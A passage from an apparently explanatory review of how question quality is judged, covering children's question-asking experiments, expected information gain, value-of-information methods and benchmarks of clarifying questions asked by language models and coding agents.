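A further experiment asked 100 children aged 3 to 5 to choose the better of two questions, twice in a row. Children who got the first choice right then heard that the answer was no, saw the remaining reasons and chose again. The younger half, who averaged about 4 years old, did no better than chance on the first choice, while 66% of the older half got it right. Of the children who reached the second choice, 69% got it right, including in games where the better type of question had changed. This suggests that the ability to judge questions develops during the preschool years, though a success rate of about 70% between two options is far from perfect.

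Children learn to recognize a good question before they learn to produce one. In Herwig's 1982 study, 5-year-olds given a constraint-seeking question and a guess chose the constraint-seeking question 46% of the time, but none of the questions they made up were of that type. First and second graders chose it about 60% of the time, and under 20% of their own questions were constraint-seeking. The 5-year-olds' result is weak evidence of good judgement, since chance would give 50%, and the Toma experiments are stronger evidence. Adults show a similar gap. In the Battleship experiment, people rarely thought of the best questions but chose well from a list. A test that supplies the questions, as QuestBench does, therefore measures only the easier skill of recognizing a good one.

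### Asking after the answer is settled

Children may also need more questions than adults because they keep asking after they have enough information to answer. *Sources of Developmental Change in the Efficiency of Information Search* (Ruggeri, Lombrozo and colleagues, 2016) describes a game designed to distinguish weak questions from redundant ones. Players saw 16 objects in nested categories. For example, eight were animals, four of the animals were birds, and two of the birds were owls. Players had to find out which category existed on an alien planet. The 14 possible answers were two large categories, four medium ones and eight small ones. The experimenter could reply "yes", "no" or "some" to each question.

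The best opening question asked about a large category, such as animals, and had an EIG of 1.30 bits. A question about birds had an EIG of 1.15 bits, and one about owls had 0.75. Adults were more likely than children to start with a large category. On average, 7-year-olds asked 4.92 questions per game, 10-year-olds 4.38 and adults 3.36. A simulated player that always chose the question with the highest EIG needed 2.85.

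Many players kept asking questions after only one possible answer remained. Of the 7-year-olds, 83% did this in at least one of their three games, as did 70% of the 10-year-olds and 52% of the adults. The 7-year-olds asked an average of 1.28 such redundant questions, and the adults 0.32. By these averages, redundant questions account for about three fifths of the difference in game length between the two groups.

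Most of the redundant questions got a no, so the children probably weren't asking just for the pleasure of hearing a yes. Difficulty finding the right words doesn't explain the pattern either, because it also appeared in a second version where players tested objects one at a time instead of asking questions. In that version, 86% of the 7-year-olds and 87% of the 10-year-olds went on testing too long, compared with 48% of the adults.

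Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that children want more certainty before they stop asking, or are worse at noticing when they have enough information. The two explanations have different implications for question quality. The researchers computed an EIG of zero for a player who has drawn every correct conclusion from the earlier answers. A child who has missed one of those conclusions is still uncertain and may learn something from a question that looks redundant to the researchers.

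### Explaining before asking

If children struggle to find useful features, practice at noticing features should improve their questions. Earlier attempts to teach better questions had mixed results. In 1972 Denney let 6-year-olds watch adults ask questions of one type or the other, and the children's questions did not change. In 1989 Courage taught 4- and 5-year-olds directly, and they then asked more constraint-seeking questions, but Courage did not measure whether they found the answer sooner.

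Ruggeri, Xu and Lombrozo tested the effect of asking 69 children, aged 4 to 6, to explain examples before playing a game. In the game, the child had to find out which kind of treat gave a monster a tummy ache, from a set of eight cupcakes and eight other treats. Before playing, one group saw four other monsters, along with treats that had and had not made each one ill, and explained why. A second group saw the same treats but only pointed to them, and a third group had no training.

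Children who explained needed 5.7 questions on average, compared with 10.0 for those who only pointed and 9.5 for those without training. The benefit was clear only in the older half, who were about 6. In that half, children who explained needed 3.7 questions, 30% of which were about a single treat, while those who only pointed needed 11.4, 92% of which were about a single treat.

A second experiment made the pointing task longer, so that both groups spent about the same time looking at the treats. The effect was smaller but still present in 7-year-olds, who needed 6.7 questions after explaining and 8.6 after pointing. The 4-year-olds did not clearly benefit from explaining.

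This supports the idea that finding features is part of the difficulty. However, cupcakes were the correct answer in the game and had also made one of the training monsters ill, and children who mentioned cupcakes while explaining needed fewer questions later. Some of the improvement may have come from already having the right answer in mind rather than from a better way of asking.

### Matching the question to the situation

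These studies changed the idea that began with Mosher and Hornsby. Ruggeri and Lombrozo argue that no type of question is always best, because the value of each type depends on how many hypotheses there are and how likely each one is. On this view, a good asker will sometimes guess. Researchers have since applied the same two types to language models, where this qualification matters just as much.

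The view now looks close to judging questions by EIG, since EIG determines which question fits. But it also considers whether the asker changes approach when the situation changes, which the EIG of a single question doesn't show. To measure that, a researcher has to observe the same kind of asker in at least two situations. The results can differ from a simple count of question types. In the ten-card study, 7- and 8-year-olds asked far fewer constraint-seeking questions than young adults but adjusted to the probabilities about as much.

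Counting question types is particularly misleading when there are few hypotheses. With three equally likely animals left, a question that covers two of them gives as much information as a guess at the third. The last question in a game also often has to single out one hypothesis. A perfect player with eight equally likely animals asks two constraint-seeking questions and then one that separates the last two animals, for a constraint-seeking share of 67%. With four animals, perfect play gives a share of 50%. Equally good askers can therefore get different scores in games of different sizes.

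When there are many hypotheses, the "constraint-seeking" category includes questions of very different value. With 100 equally likely hypotheses, a question about a feature that 50 of them share has an EIG of 1 bit. A question about a feature that only two share has an EIG of 0.14 bits, which is not much better than the 0.08 bits for guessing a single hypothesis.

The counts also depend on how researchers classify the questions. Suppose only one of the remaining reasons for being late involves a bus. "Was it something to do with the bus?" then sounds like a constraint-seeking question but tests a single hypothesis. Ruggeri and Lombrozo call such questions pseudoconstraint-seeking and count them as hypothesis-scanning. In their study with the ten cards, these made up 24% of the young adults' questions, 12% of the older children's and 3% of the youngest group's. Classifying questions by wording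 alone would raise the constraint-seeking share from 51% to 75% for the young adults and from 23% to 26% for the youngest group, widening the measured gap between them from 28 to 49 percentage points. The second study had no list of hypotheses, so the researchers could not identify such questions. Two coders agreed almost perfectly in both studies, so the problem is the definition rather than careless coding.

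Vocabulary also affects the scores. A child may see that the horse and cow belong together but not know the word "hooves". The type of question the child asks then reflects language as much as strategy.

Finally, sorting questions by type assesses only how they are formulated, which is one part of asking. *Question-asking in childhood* (Ronfard, Zambrana and colleagues, 2018) divides asking into noticing that information is missing, formulating a question, deciding whether to ask someone, and evaluating the answer and following it up. A child who asks whether the animal has four legs, hears yes and then guesses the penguin still gets credit for a constraint-seeking question, even though the guess contradicts the answer.

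## Judging a question by the decision it improves

Lindley intended expected information gain (EIG) for experiments that add to knowledge, but many people ask questions because they have a decision to make. A travel agent asks about dates so that they can book the right flight. For these people, a question is good if its answer leads to a better choice, and removing uncertainty matters only as far as it improves that choice.

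The theory comes from statistics and business. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer wanted to apply the theory of utility and probability to "the economic analysis of typical sampling problems", so that a firm could work out whether another sample was worth its cost. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) extended the idea to any fact a decision-maker might pay to learn.

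### Working out the value

The net value of a question is

net value = Σ P(a) Vₐ − V − c

where V is the expected outcome of the best choice the asker can make now, P(a) is the probability of answer a, Vₐ is the expected outcome of the best choice after that answer, and c is the cost of asking. Without the cost, the formula gives the value of information. An asker should ask only if the net value is positive.

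Leaving aside the burden of asking, a question's value is never negative, because an asker who gets an unhelpful answer can ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. The value is zero if the same choice would be best after every possible answer. An answer can also help by giving permission, which *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) allows for in its version of the formula. The answer to "May I charge your card?" may reveal nothing new about what the user wants, but a yes lets the assistant go ahead.

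In Howard's example, a construction company wins a contract only if its bid is the lowest. Suppose the job will cost the company between $0 and $1 million and the lowest rival bid will be between $0 and $2 million, with every amount equally likely. The company's best bid is $1.25 million, which brings an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning the rival bid would double the expected profit, because the company could bid just below that bid whenever doing so was worthwhile. Learning its own cost instead would raise the expected profit by only about $10,000. Knowing the rival bid is therefore worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, even though a question that halves the range of either figure removes the same 1 bit of uncertainty.

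### Three questions about a flight

Suppose an assistant has to book a flight to London but doesn't know three things. The user is equally likely to prefer the morning or the evening flight. The preferred flight is worth 10 units to the user and the other is worth 6. The trip is equally likely to be for work or for pleasure, but the same ticket is best in both cases. Finally, there is a 5% chance that the user's passport still shows a former surname, which the assistant has on file. A ticket in the wrong name would leave the user 20 units worse off.

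If the assistant books without asking, it picks the right time in half of cases, for an average of 8 units. A 5% chance of losing 20 units to a wrong name lowers that average by 1, to 7.

| Question | EIG | Expected outcome after the answer | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you prefer the morning or the evening? | 1.00 bit | 9 | 2 |
| Is the trip for work or for pleasure? | 1.00 bit | 7 | 0 |
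| Does your passport show your former surname? | 0.29 bits | 8 | 1 |

An assistant that ranks questions by EIG would rank the first two equally and the passport question last. If each question costs 0.5 units, an assistant that uses the value of information would ask about the time and the passport, then book without knowing the purpose of the trip. If a ticket in the wrong name cost 200 units, the passport question would be worth 10 units, but its EIG would still be only 0.29 bits.

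Probability gain, the alternative to EIG described earlier, is the special case of the value of information in which a correct guess is worth 1, a wrong guess is worth 0, and nothing is subtracted for asking the question.

### Ranking questions on a help forum

Rao and Daumé's *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) was an early use of this idea to rank clarifying questions. In their example, a forum user wants help with environment variables on the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the user can answer it and the answer will probably help. The user could also answer a question about the make of their wifi card, but the answer wouldn't help. Asking whether they run one particular build of Ubuntu is too specific, because the likely answer is no, which rules out very little.

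Their method scores a question by averaging the usefulness of its possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. It leaves out the current value and the burden of asking, which don't affect the ranking if they are the same for every question. They trained it on about 62,000 StackExchange posts, each paired with another user's question and the reply. For a new post, the method ranks ten candidate questions taken from similar posts.

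Two experts judged the candidate questions for each of 500 posts. In 27.7% of cases, the method's top choice was a question that at least one expert had called the best. The figure was 25.2% for a neural network of the same size that used the same information but did not average over possible answers, and 17.5% for random choice. When Rao and Daumé excluded the question that someone had actually asked about each post, the neural methods no longer differed significantly.

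The measure of usefulness was also only indirectly related to a real decision. Rao and Daumé trained it to give high scores to the question and answer that belonged to a post and low scores to those from other posts. It therefore reflects what forum users tend to ask, and nobody checked whether the answers helped to solve the problem.

### When the stakes differ

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the full calculation to language models, including a cost for each question. One of their tests combines an animal-guessing game, where a correct answer earns 1 unit, with medical diagnosis, where it earns 10. Each question costs the same in both.

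One case of each kind illustrates the effect. In the medical case, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. A rule that stops at 90% confidence would have given that diagnosis, which was wrong. The model estimated that another question was worth 0.70 units, well above the cost of 0.05, so it kept asking and changed its diagnosis to constipation. In the animal game, the model stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident, because another question was no longer worth more than it cost.

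In another test, the model has to pick which of three flights a user would prefer after seeing five of the user's earlier choices. When GPT-4.1 used the value of information to decide whether to ask, it earned an average reward of 0.36 with about 1.5 questions per user. When it always asked a fixed number of questions, it needed four to earn the same reward. When it asked until it was 90% confident, it earned only 0.24 with 2.8 questions, so the extra questions evidently didn't help it choose the right flight.

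### Simulating the answer before asking

These tests have a short list of possible actions, but an assistant that writes its own answers does not. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with REVOIR, a method that uses a language model to simulate how the conversation would continue.

The question "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" could refer to the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, or the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. REVOIR first has the model list five things the user might mean and rate how well each fits the conversation. It then turns the ratings into weights that add up to 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes only two possibilities, with a weight of 0.6 on the 1947 film and 0.4 on the remake.

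REVOIR then estimates the value of answering immediately. The model drafts an answer, scores it from 0 to 1 against each possible intent, and takes the weighted average of the scores. "Edmund Gwenn" scores 1 if the user means the 1947 film and 0 otherwise, so its value is 0.6.

To estimate the value of asking, the model proposes several questions. For each one, it simulates the reply that a user with each intent would give, updates the weights, then drafts and scores the answer it would give next. "Which film do you mean?" leads to the right name in both cases, so it is worth 1 minus the penalty for asking. With a penalty of 0.1, asking is worth 0.9. Answering immediately is worth 0.6, so REVOIR asks.

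The decision can change if the user is able to correct a wrong answer. Suppose a correction, like a question, reduces the value of a right answer by 0.1. The assistant that says "Edmund Gwenn" is right 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time the user corrects it, and its second answer is worth 0.9. Answering first is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, which is better than asking. This is because answering first loses the 0.1 only when the guess is wrong, instead of every time.

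This reasoning assumes that a wrong first attempt does no harm, which is true when the assistant answers a question about a film but not when it buys the wrong ticket. Other work on the value of information also implies that timing matters, but *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that it does not measure how much.

REVOIR evaluates only one question ahead, so it can stop too soon. Suppose two colleagues are each equally likely to take the morning or the evening flight, and an assistant has to order one taxi or two. Learning either colleague's flight still leaves an even chance that they travel together, so neither question is worth anything by itself, but the two answers together determine how many taxis to order. EIG gives each question 1 bit and would lead the assistant to ask both. An assistant that can word its own questions could avoid the problem by asking whether the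 colleagues are on the same flight.

### Value against information gain

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built a version of REVOIR that maximizes EIG, changing only the reward. If the asker's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the user's true intent, and asking carries no penalty, the value of a question is exactly its EIG. The two versions share the same beliefs, simulated replies and penalties for asking, so the comparison between them is unusually direct.

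They tested both on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions with several valid answers each. One model played the user, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. Penalties depended on a word budget, and a larger budget allowed longer messages without a penalty. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, when its first answer ended the conversation.

| Word budget (assistant / user) | Questions, by value | Score, by value | Questions, by EIG | Score, by EIG |
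|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| 200 / 100 | 4.0 | 0.544 | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| 300 / 150 | 5.2 | 0.550 | 8.2 | 0.529 |
| 400 / 200 | 5.6 | 0.553 | 9.1 | 0.536 |

The version that used value scored higher at all seven budgets tested, but only by 0.004 to 0.028. Even a perfect set of questions could not have raised the score much, because the model scored 0.495 without asking anything and 0.619 when it saw the right answer and only had to rephrase it. The reduction in questions is clearer than the improvement in answers, since the EIG version kept asking about details that did not change its answers.

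When the user could correct the answer, the EIG version had the higher best score, 0.577 against 0.569, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 3.6. In the first setting, an ordinary prompt to reason before asking or answering scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions, about the same as REVOIR with the same number of questions.

REVOIR had a larger advantage on ADAPT, where a model carries out simulated household tasks for a user with hidden preferences. For example, it might make an omelette for someone who wants non-dairy milk. The score is the share of the user's preferences that the finished task satisfies. REVOIR scored 59% for users whose profiles it had seen as examples and 56% for new users. A policy fine-tuned to ask questions in this setting scored about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

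REVOIR also beat a policy of always asking by about 6 percentage points, which is odd if extra answers can never hurt. The lead seems to come from the example profiles, which show what other users like, rather than from better questions. Without the profiles, REVOIR satisfied 50 to 52% of preferences, about the same as always asking, but asked one-eleventh as many questions. The comparison with EIG covered only CondAmbigQA, so it is unclear whether choosing questions by value would have a bigger advantage over EIG in tasks like these.

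### Questions that change a program

A coding agent has a simpler way to check whether an answer matters. It can write a version of the program for each answer and see whether the versions behave differently. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to decide which questions are worth asking a developer.

Suppose a user asks for a program that finds the most common word in a text. An agent might ask what to do about a tie, or whether to store the counts in a list or a table. CONTRA has a model generate many such questions, with two plausible answers to each. It discards any question that isn't about how the program should behave or whose answer is already in the request. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs per answer, and CONTRA runs all six on the same inputs.

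An output counts only if at least two of the three programs written for an answer agree on it, which reduces the effect of a bug in one program. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input. It would keep the question about ties if one of the test inputs contains a tie, but it would drop the question about storing the counts, because the user would get the same word either way. CONTRA then chooses from the remaining questions, taking account of the developer's earlier replies, and may ask up to five.

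Fang and colleagues tested this on 419 programming tasks with missing requirements and 80 complete ones. They measured precision, the share of the agent's questions that matched a not-yet-covered item on a list of needed questions, and recall, the share of the list that the agent covered. Averaged over four models, CONTRA had a precision of 45% and a recall of 38%. The next-best method on the two measures combined, which let the model decide when to ask, had a precision of 33% and a recall of 24%.

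The behaviour test explained only part of this. When Fang and colleagues removed it from the GPT-5-mini version, precision fell from 36% to 28%, but recall rose from 35% to 39%. The test evidently rejects some questions that developers need to answer, perhaps because none of the inputs reveals the difference.

Better questions also made little difference to the finished code. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.3% of the programs passed all their tests, compared with 56.1% when the model decided for itself whether to ask. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 64.6% and 62.5%. One possible reason is that CONTRA checks whether an answer changes the program but not how much the change matters. A difference on one rare input counts as much as a difference on every input. In the flight example, such a test would reject the question about the trip's purpose but could not rank the other two.

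### Where the numbers come from

The main objection to the value of information is that somebody has to supply the numbers used to rank the questions. If the less convenient flight were worth 8.5 units instead of 6, asking about the time would be worth 0.75 units instead of 2, and the passport question would become the better one, though the EIG of both would stay the same. A researcher who doesn't know how much the user dislikes the less convenient flight can't say which question the assistant should ask first.

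How much to penalize a question is just as uncertain. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to the tenth question as to the first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply no penalty on CondAmbigQA to a message that stays within the word budget, so a system can ask any number of short questions without penalty. Ta and colleagues penalize each token at a rate they chose themselves. None of these penalties is based on measurements of how much users mind answering questions.

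The reward can also be wrong. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the question about Santa directly, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. With some reasoning allowed, this model's direct answers outscored every method that asked questions, because the scoring did not penalize length. If a list like this counts as a complete success, there is little reason to ask which film the user means. Some users would be happy with the list, but others would prefer one name. When people compared pairs of answers and preferred one, they agreed with the scoring model in 41 of 57 cases.

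Finally, the model's estimate of what a question will achieve may be wrong. Dong and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on the task that combined animals and diagnoses, varying the penalty for each question. At a penalty of 0.05 units, the value-of-information method scored 5.01 units, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored less than the best alternative, and at 0.20 it lost 0.96 units, when never asking would have lost nothing. With accurate estimates, the method should not do worse on average than never asking, so the model's estimates of its questions' value were probably too high.

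A defender of the approach can reply that every rule for asking makes assumptions about penalties and rewards, even if nobody writes them down. A model that always stops at 90% confidence treats a wrong diagnosis as no more serious than a wrong guess about an animal. A model that maximizes EIG treats every bit as equally useful. When researchers state their assumptions as numbers, others can change the numbers and check whether the result still holds.

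Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score for each question or correction, varied the penalty, and compared the best setting of each method. REVOIR scored highest once the penalty exceeded 0.008 when the first answer was final, or 0.002 when the user could correct it. These penalties are very small, since a perfect answer scores 1. REVOIR's advantage therefore depends on penalizing questions, but not on the exact size of the penalty.

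*Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?* (2025) also provides some evidence that estimates of value match what people find useful. People rated questions with high estimated value as more useful than questions with high EIG.

This reply is most convincing when there is an agreed way to measure the outcome, such as the price of a ticket or the tests a program must pass. It is less convincing for something like a Valentine's card, because the assistant needs to ask about the user's taste but would already have to know something about that taste to work out what the answer is worth.

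## Judging a question by the facts it obtains

Expected information gain (EIG) requires a probability for every hypothesis, and the value of information also requires a value for every outcome. Researchers can avoid both requirements by writing problems that leave out a known piece of information. They then count a question as right if its answer supplies that information and wrong otherwise.

The problem about Janet's eggs shows the appeal of this approach. Every asker needs to ask "How many eggs did she have?" to solve the problem, but the question's EIG depends on what the asker expects. The EIG is 3.6 bits if the asker considers every number from 1 to 12 equally likely, and 10 bits if the range is 1 to 1,000. A short program can also check whether the answer would settle the problem, so nobody has to rate the question.

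A known gap also makes it easier to see why a dialogue failed. Huang and colleagues point out that when a simulated user replies in its own words, the cause can be a bad question, an unhelpful reply or a reply that doesn't correspond to anything in the problem. If the asker has to request one named fact at a time and a program looks up the value, the asker can miss information only by requesting the wrong facts or stopping too soon.

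Li and colleagues, who created QuestBench, add that many other tests have no single right question. The best question to ask someone who wants a laptop depends on the person. Two sensible askers could therefore ask different questions, and a scorer would have little reason to mark either down.

This approach gives some of the same results as judging questions by the decisions they improve. In the flight example, the right ticket depends on the user's preferred time and the name in the passport, but not on the purpose of the trip, so the question about the purpose counts as a poor one under both approaches. However, under a list of required facts, the questions about the time and the name count as equally good, even if a ticket in the wrong name would be far worse for the user than a flight at the wrong time.

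### One missing fact

Each QuestBench problem consists of variables, rules that connect them, values for some of the variables, and a target variable to work out. Li and colleagues call a variable sufficient if learning its value would settle the target, whatever that value turned out to be.

Suppose the rules are that Alice is stubborn if she is both jittery and strange, and that all stubborn people are strange. Alice is jittery, and the model has to find out whether she is stubborn. "Is Alice strange?" is a right question, because a yes means she is stubborn by the first rule, and a no means she isn't by the second. Without the second rule, the question would be wrong, because she could be stubborn for some other reason even if the answer were no.

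The real logic problems are much larger, with 38 variables and 48 rules on average. To build them, the researchers looked for two sets of facts that differed in a single fact, one making the target true and the other making it false. They removed that fact and checked that the target had become uncertain. If any one of several variables would be enough to determine the target, asking about any of them counts as correct.

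A simple program that searches ten steps deep finds a right question in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

The leading models of early 2025 often failed to find the right question even when they could do the reasoning. GPT-4o solved at least one completed version of each of the 1,150 logic problems but chose a right question for only 27% of them. Solving one version is a lenient test of reasoning, because each completed problem has a true-or-false answer that a model could guess. Still, the correlation between solving problems and choosing questions was modest, at 0.24 for logic and 0.40 for planning.

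Detecting that a fact was missing correlated even more weakly with identifying which one, at about 0.1 in logic and planning. In planning, the models rarely detected missing facts. Three leading models answered "not sure" in fewer than 5% of cases, though 42% of the problems lacked a necessary fact.

### Several missing facts

QuestBench ends after one question. MT-InfoSeek, by Huang and colleagues, extends the method to problems that lack several facts. A set of facts is sufficient if learning all of them would settle the target, whatever their values. The smallest sufficient sets are called minimal sufficient sets, and k is the number of facts in each. QuestBench covers the case where k is 1.

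In their example, a hidden animal can swim and must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The asker may ask about three traits.

| Animal | Gills | Lays eggs | Feathers | Answers needed to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | yes | some do | no | 1 |
| Dolphin | no | no | no | 2 |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| Turtle | no | yes | no | 3 |

Two traits are not always enough. Gills and eggs don't separate the penguin from the turtle, and gills and feathers don't separate the dolphin from the turtle. An asker who leaves out gills could mistake a shark for a dolphin or a turtle. The minimal sufficient set therefore contains all three traits, and k is 3.

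Some animals need fewer answers than this. The answer about gills is enough to identify a shark, and the answer about feathers is enough to identify a penguin, because no other animal on the list has feathers. Huang and colleagues write that the penguin needs all three answers, but this contradicts their own definition. The turtle does need all three, because an egg-laying animal without feathers could still be a shark.

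Final sufficiency accounts for this because it depends only on whether the answers received determine the target. An asker who learns that the animal has gills has enough information after one question, even though k is 3.

The benchmark's structured tasks cover logic, school mathematics, gene regulation and clinical diagnosis. In each, the asker chooses from a limited set of facts. In all but clinical diagnosis, a program answers the questions. It is designed to be unhelpful, so when the rules allow more than one reply, it gives the one that keeps the most outcomes open.

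### Knowing that something is missing, and what

Huang and colleagues first showed models the logic problems and asked how many facts were missing. The models hardly ever said that nothing was missing, but they tended to underestimate the number. When k was 2, they underestimated it about four times as often as they overestimated it. GPT-5 was right 94% of the time when one fact was missing, 50% when two were and 26% when three were.

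The models also struggled to identify which facts they needed. When they had to choose the facts in advance, no model named exactly the minimal sufficient set in more than 40% of problems with k = 2, or in more than 20% with k = 3. Giving them k helped only a little. For at least some models, the difficulty was in choosing the facts rather than reasoning from them. Qwen3.5-35B solved every problem with two missing facts once it had them, but named the exact set in only 3% of cases.

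Naming the exact set in advance is a harsh test, though, because a nearly correct set gets no credit. In a dialogue, the asker can also choose its second question after hearing the answer to the first. GPT-5 named the exact set in only 17.5% of the problems with k = 3 but obtained enough information in 95.5% of the dialogues about them.

The table shows how four models did in those dialogues. Half of the tasks have the answer yes, so a model that lacks information can still be right half the time by guessing. The last column gives the expected accuracy of a model that always answers correctly when it has enough information and guesses at random when it doesn't.

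| Model | Questions asked | Had enough information | Answered correctly | Expected with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.7 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5 | 85.8% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.8 | 40.5% | 67.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.7 | 27.5% | 61.8% | 63.8% |

For all four models, actual accuracy is within three points of the figure in the last column, so nearly all the wrong answers probably came from missing facts rather than faulty reasoning. Accuracy alone would not show how seldom Qwen3-30B obtained the facts it needed.

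Qwen3-30B often stopped asking questions too soon, even though its instructions said that the initial facts were insufficient. When the researchers rejected any answer that came before the third question, the model obtained enough information in 53.2% of dialogues, almost twice as many as before. The rule made little difference to GPT-5-mini.

GPT-5 had the opposite fault and kept asking questions after it had enough information in 81.5% of these dialogues, much like the children in the alien planet game. Final sufficiency doesn't penalize the extra questions, so it has to be read alongside the number of questions asked.

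The results also depend heavily on the subject, so a score from one subject is a poor guide to how well a model asks questions in general. In one of the gene regulation tasks, the model is given the rules by which genes switch each other on and off, and must work out whether a particular gene ends up active. With three facts missing, GPT-5 obtained enough information in 60% of these tasks and 95.5% of the logic tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 95.5% of the gene tasks and 38% of the logic tasks.

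### Wrong first questions and wrong order

A wrong first question often does little harm if the second is good. Huang and colleagues compared logic dialogues whose first question asked for a fact in the minimal sufficient set with dialogues whose first question did not but whose second did. The shares of dialogues that obtained enough information were within 5 percentage points for 12 of 14 models and under 10 points apart for all 14. The comparison doesn't show how often models recover from a wrong first question, because the second group includes only dialogues with a good second question.

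Persistence mattered more as the number of missing facts grew. With one missing fact, models that asked better questions in the first three turns were more likely to obtain enough information (a correlation of 0.60 across models). With three missing facts, that correlation disappeared, while the correlation between the number of questions asked and obtaining enough information rose from 0.19 to 0.66. Tests that score only the opening question, such as QuestBench, would not measure the effect of persistence.

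The order of questions matters in the clinical tasks, which use 59 diagnostic procedures taken mainly from a medical textbook. For a patient with pelvic pain, for example, the first step is to ask whether the pain is acute or chronic, because the answer determines which examination comes next. The model has to obtain the missing findings and then choose the right recommendation. Models chose the right recommendation more often when they followed the procedure's order, even among dialogues in which they obtained every necessary finding. The effect remained when the researchers gave the models the full text of all the procedures.

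This result is slightly puzzling, because the order in which findings arrive doesn't change which recommendation they support. Models may interpret a finding less well when they don't yet know why it matters. Alternatively, because the models chose the order themselves, a model that understood a case well may have both asked in the right order and reached the right conclusion. The number of required findings a model obtained predicted accuracy better than the order did.

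### From puzzles to software

Outside puzzles, this approach suits software, because a programmer can write down what a program must do and test whether it does it. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) uses three faulty versions of each of 750 programming problems. One lacks the goal, one lacks a requirement, and one replaces a precise term with a vague one. GPT-4o wrote the 2,250 faulty versions, and three software engineers reviewed them.

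If a problem no longer says that a list must be in descending order, the annotators record that requirement as missing. If the agent asks about the order, a scripted user replies, "Sort it descending." The scorer counts the missing requirements the agent recovered and notes the turn at which it recovered each one.

The average turn of recovery is misleading by itself, because it ignores requirements that the agent never recovered. ClarEval therefore also has a score called efficiency-adjusted recall, which gives a requirement recovered on turn t a credit of

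1 / log₂(t + 1)

and divides the total credit by the number of missing requirements. The credit is 1 on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third. Suppose two requirements are missing. An agent that recovers one on the first turn and the other on the third scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. An agent that recovers one on the first turn and then stops has a lower average turn, but it scores only 0.5.

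| Agent | Goals covered by first message | Requirements recovered by the end | Average turn of recovery | Efficiency-adjusted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Coder | 86.7% | 95.1% | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 84.7% | 93.0% | 1.9 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.2% | 82.3% | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 85.5% | 64.3% | 2.4 | 0.37 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 83.3% | 39.6% | 1.6 | 0.29 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 81.7% | 38.5% | 1.6 | 0.28 |

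The figures in the last column are approximate because they apply the discount to each agent's average turn instead of to each requirement. In the example, this method would give the first agent 0.63 instead of 0.75.

The agents' first messages were about equally good, but by the end the agents had recovered between 38.5% and 95.1% of the requirements. Aider, a coding tool running on GPT-5 here, recovered less than half as many as GPT-5-Coder, so the software around a model may affect its questions as much as the model does.

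Li, Wu and Chang also tested how much the missing information mattered. GPT-4o wrote correct programs for 89% of the problems when it was given the clarifications, but for only 9% of the faulty versions without them. This shows that the facts on the list were necessary, but not that the agents' questions led to better programs, because GPT-4o didn't have to ask for the clarifications.

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that connection more directly with newer models. They based 100 tasks on jobs from the freelancing site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some files, then questions a simulated client who knows the full requirements. It can ask as many questions as it likes, but only before it starts writing the software.

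The researchers then make two copies of the agent's conversation. In one, the agent writes the software, which must pass every test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. There are 512 questions in total, and a model judge gives 1 point for a correct answer and half a point for a partly correct one. Because the two copies are separate, the judge's questions can't give the agent hints about what to build.

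| Model | Understood the requirements | Software passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0% | 63% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 81.3% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1% | 57% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.9% | 49% |
| GLM-5.3 | 76.8% | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 73.2% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.8% | 49% |

The two scores have a correlation of 0.89, but with only nine models, this could just mean that stronger models are better at both understanding requirements and writing code. A second experiment gives better evidence because it kept the model the same and varied the information available to it. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks when it could not ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore helped both models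 a great deal, but they still missed facts they needed.

A model can earn part of its score for understanding without asking any questions. Luna scored 41% and Flash 35% this way, presumably because the request and the files revealed part of what the client wanted. A separate count of the client's replies showed that the models fully uncovered only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request.

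Understanding a requirement did not guarantee working code either. When a model described a requirement correctly, its software passed the matching tests 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 34% to 68% when the description was wrong. In one task, Luna's description correctly required an error for invalid data, but its program turned the data into an empty list and carried on. From the software tests alone, this would have looked like a failure to find out what the client wanted.

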